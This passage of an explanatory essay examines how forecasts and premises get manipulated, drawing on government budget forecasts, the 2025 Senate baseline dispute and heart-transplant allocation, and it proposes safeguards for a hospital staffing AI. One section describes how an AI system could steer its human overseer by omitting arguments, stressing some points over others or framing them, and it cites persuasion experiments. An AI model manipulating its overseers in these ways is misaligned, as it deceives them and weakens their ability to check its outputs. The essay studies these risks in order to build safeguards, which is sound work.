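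One disputed forecast isn't enough to show whether governments do this regularly. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. On average, governments overestimated both growth and their budget balance, and the errors were larger for forecasts further ahead.

| Years ahead | Growth overestimated by (percentage points) | Budget balance overestimated by (% of GDP) | Share of GDP that the growth error could explain |
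|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the growth error by about a half, because Frankel found that each extra point of growth improves the budget balance by about half a per cent of GDP (sᵢ in the formula above). By this estimate, optimism about growth could account for more than half of the optimism about budgets at every horizon.

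Optimism alone doesn't prove manipulation. Officials may sincerely expect a boom to last, and Frankel found that forecasts were also too optimistic in slumps. Evidence from the euro area points more strongly to manipulation. Member governments agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and from 1999 to 2007 they "assiduously and inaccurately" avoided forecasting deficits above that limit, according to Frankel and Schreger (2016). Private forecasters, who weren't bound by the limit, showed no such pattern. Some governments may have sincerely planned to obey the rule and failed, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time they miss.

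The habit is not universal in more recent data. In a VoxEU summary of their work, Beetsma and colleagues report an average budget error close to zero across all 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2020. Countries such as Italy, Belgium and Portugal were systematically too optimistic, while others were too pessimistic.

The euro area's rule limited a conclusion, the deficit, but let governments set an important premise, the growth forecast. Frankel concludes that political leaders met their targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. A hospital that banned overseers from editing the nurse figure but let them edit the admissions forecast could expect the same response. Committee members do something similar when they try to block a decision by voting against a premise they believe.

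### A premise changed in public

In June 2025, the US Senate changed a premise openly, and the estimated effect of a bill on the deficit moved by almost $4 trillion. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. To estimate what a bill costs, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which is nonpartisan, compares it with a baseline, a projection of the budget without the bill:

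cost = deficit with the bill − deficit in the baseline

Extending the tax cuts increases the deficit under a "current law" baseline, which assumes that they expire on schedule. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill Budget, Economic, and Distributional Effects* (2025) explains that extending them appears to cost nothing under a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that they continue anyway.

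Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose current policy as the baseline. On that baseline, which assumed the extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 law, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over ten years. Measured against current law, the same bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). The figures for the bill's tax section come from a CBO letter, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), and those for the final law come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

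| Ten-year effect on deficits | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Its tax section alone | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| The law as enacted | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

Taxes, spending and the eventual deficit under the bill are the same in both columns. Only the comparison differs.

The choice mattered because the Senate was using reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but restricts the bill's effect on later deficits. According to the CBO letter, the tax section would raise deficits after 2034 on the current-law baseline but not on Graham's. When Democrats objected, the presiding officer ruled that the Senate had to rely on the Budget Committee's figures and would recognise a violation only if the committee's chairman reported one. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2025) lists two votes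 upholding the rulings, both 53 to 47.

In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2025), Graham said that the budget resolution gave him authority to set the baseline and that earlier chairmen had changed theirs. Mike Crapo, a fellow Republican, objected that current law treats not raising taxes as causing a deficit. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that no chairman had ever created such a baseline for reconciliation. Democrats had also asked to meet with the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, about whether the baseline was allowed. Deseret News (2025) reported that they were refused and that the committee's spokesperson considered a meeting unnecessary because the law already gave Graham the authority.

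This premise override was very easy to trace. The public could see who changed the baseline, what he changed and what difference it made, and outsiders could reverse the change. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* converted the estimate back to current law and added interest. Despite this openness, a supporter of the bill could still choose the premise that made the bill comply with the rules. Whether that was manipulation or a legitimate choice depends on which baseline the rules should use, which the parties still dispute.

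Current-law baselines can be abused too. Frankel described in 2011 how American politicians gave tax cuts "phony expiration dates" to make them look cheaper, while publicly saying they would extend the cuts. Switching between baselines makes the problem worse. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and Congress passes it for five years, at an estimated cost of $500 billion on a current-law baseline. If Congress then extends it for another five years on a current-policy baseline, the estimated cost of the extension is zero, so the estimates leave out half of the tax cut's $1 trillion cost.

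### When the premise is true

People outside the organisation can manipulate a system through the information they give it. This can be easy with AI agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that simple cues on web pages strongly influenced which products shopping agents chose.

An outsider doesn't have to supply false information to manipulate a decision. In the United States, national rules rank patients who need a heart transplant, and their doctors supply the facts. New rules in October 2018 gave more weight to the machines that support a patient's heart. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that stable patients with long-term implanted pumps lost priority, while patients on certain temporary devices gained it. One of these devices is the balloon pump, which doctors place in the main artery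 to help the heart.

The use of balloon pumps before a transplant then rose by more than 300%, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review that mentions bias among doctors as a possible reason. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at patients with three less common kinds of heart disease. Most joined the waiting list in tier 4 but had moved up to tier 2 by the time of their transplant. Balloon pumps seem to explain the move, even though the devices that earn priority don't generally help patients with these conditions.

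If a doctor fits a balloon pump mainly to move her patient up the list, she changes the fact itself, so her record of the pump is true. An auditor who checks the record against the patient will find no error. The rules treat the pump as a sign of urgent illness, and each pump fitted to gain priority makes that sign less reliable.

The increase also has innocent explanations. The new rules were supposed to favour sicker patients, and better devices may now keep people alive who would once have become too ill for a transplant. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that fewer high-urgency patients died or deteriorated while waiting after the change, and that three-year survival stayed about the same. The study excluded patients on one type of heart-lung machine. Its results are reassuring about high-urgency patients as a group, but they are little evidence of what happened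 to lower-tier patients who waited longer because a balloon pump had moved someone else ahead of them.

One remedy is to rank patients by measurements that a doctor can't easily change through her choice of treatment. The 2018 rules partly do this by requiring a patient with a balloon pump to also meet strict criteria for blood flow and pressure to reach tier 2.

### Choosing what the overseer sees

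An AI system can also influence a decision by omitting an argument, without stating anything false. In the earlier example of the argument-scoring system, the claim that the hospital needs extra nurses scored 0.35 when the model gave one argument for it (0.6) and one against (0.9). If the model had omitted the argument against, the score would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, and the hospital would have called in more nurses. An overseer who can correct the arguments she sees may still not notice that one is missing.

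Experiments suggest that selective emphasis influences people. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results on four debated health topics. Some also saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes, intentions and policy support, even when the summaries were not at the top of the page. The effect was stronger among people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more, so an experienced overseer might resist it better than a new one.

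A conversation gives a system more ways to steer the overseer. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 tried to steer people towards particular policies. These people earned a bonus for choosing the policy that best fit their assigned values, so they had a reason to resist. As the title indicates, a model can be persuasive without planning around what its listener knows and wants, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a system is safe just because it has no detailed picture of the overseer.

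Framing is harder to detect than omission. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, 240 participants discussed a recommendation with an AI. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but, for some participants, fitted the AI's style to their personality or its arguments to their background and values. A hospital's log of premises would look the same however the AI framed them, so an auditor would need the full conversation to see the framing.

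In these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI should promote, so the results show that steering is possible, not that systems in use do it on purpose. But any short summary leaves something out, and the omissions can favour one side even if nobody intended it.

This kind of influence weakens one of the main advantages of premise overrides. If the system stresses a norovirus outbreak at a school and the overseer raises the forecast to 220, the record will show the new figure as her own judgement. A conclusion override lets her act on something the system never displayed, such as her memory of the last outbreak, although a slanted summary can influence that decision too. The hospital could reduce this influence by deciding for itself which premises the system must always show, and in what order. It could also make the overseer pause and reflect. *First Impressions* (2026) cites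 research on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection made people rely less on AI and decide more accurately.

### Which safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is a plausible range for each premise, which limits dᵢ in the formula. The hospital might let an overseer change admissions by up to 10% without approval. But a manager who pushes several premises to the edge of their ranges can still change the result a lot, so the hospital also needs a limit on their combined effect. It could require a second signature whenever the changes together add or remove more than 3 nurses. With a second signature, an overseer should also be able to enter values outside the range, for cases such as a new disease.

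Setting the premises before anyone sees the result makes goal-seeking harder. This works best for complicated systems, because if the calculation is just dividing by 5, an overseer can work out the result of a forecast of 220 in advance. The premises also have to stay fixed. CBO published its usual baseline in January 2025, months before the Senate's vote, but that made little difference once the chairman could substitute a different one. If the hospital allows reruns, it should save all of them so that readers can see how many attempts came before the approved plan.

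Giving the choice to an independent body removes some of the motive. In Chile, two panels of experts estimate how far the economy is from its long-run trend and the medium-term price of copper, the country's main export. Politicians still decide how to spend the money. Frankel found no optimistic bias in Chile's forecasts, which underestimated growth a year ahead by an average of 0.8 percentage points from 1977 to 2009. Chile created the system only in 2000, so the panels can't explain that whole record. The copper boom of 2003 to 2008 is better evidence, because the government saved most of the extra revenue instead of assuming that high prices would last.

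Independent bodies differ in how much power they have. EU rules let governments write their own growth forecasts if an independent institution endorses them. Beetsma and colleagues would prefer the institutions to produce the forecasts themselves. They call refusing endorsement the "nuclear option", which institutions will use only as a last resort, so governments keep some room to be optimistic. In the Senate's case, a politician chose the premise for an independent office's calculations.

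Independent forecasts can also be wrong. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010 to keep politics out of official forecasts, found that its five-year-ahead forecasts had overestimated annual growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points, WDEZ reported. Other forecasters made similar errors, which suggests the mistake was honest.

The last safeguard is to audit whether one person's changes consistently push the result in the same direction. The auditor should classify each change by its effect on the result, since raising admissions and lowering patients per nurse both add nurses. Suppose 11 of an overseer's 12 changes in a year added nurses. If additions and reductions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But she may have stepped in only during outbreaks, when adding nurses was right, so the auditor also has to look at outcomes.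 If she raised the forecast by 20 patients on average, and actual admissions exceeded the original forecast by 18, her changes were sound. If they exceeded it by 1, she should have to explain her changes.

Conclusion overrides are easier to count but harder to audit against outcomes, because the hospital has no actual figure to compare with 44 nurses. Some premises can't be checked this way either. No later event will show whether current law or current policy was the right baseline, so the only protection is to decide who chooses the baseline, and when, before anyone knows which choice will help them.
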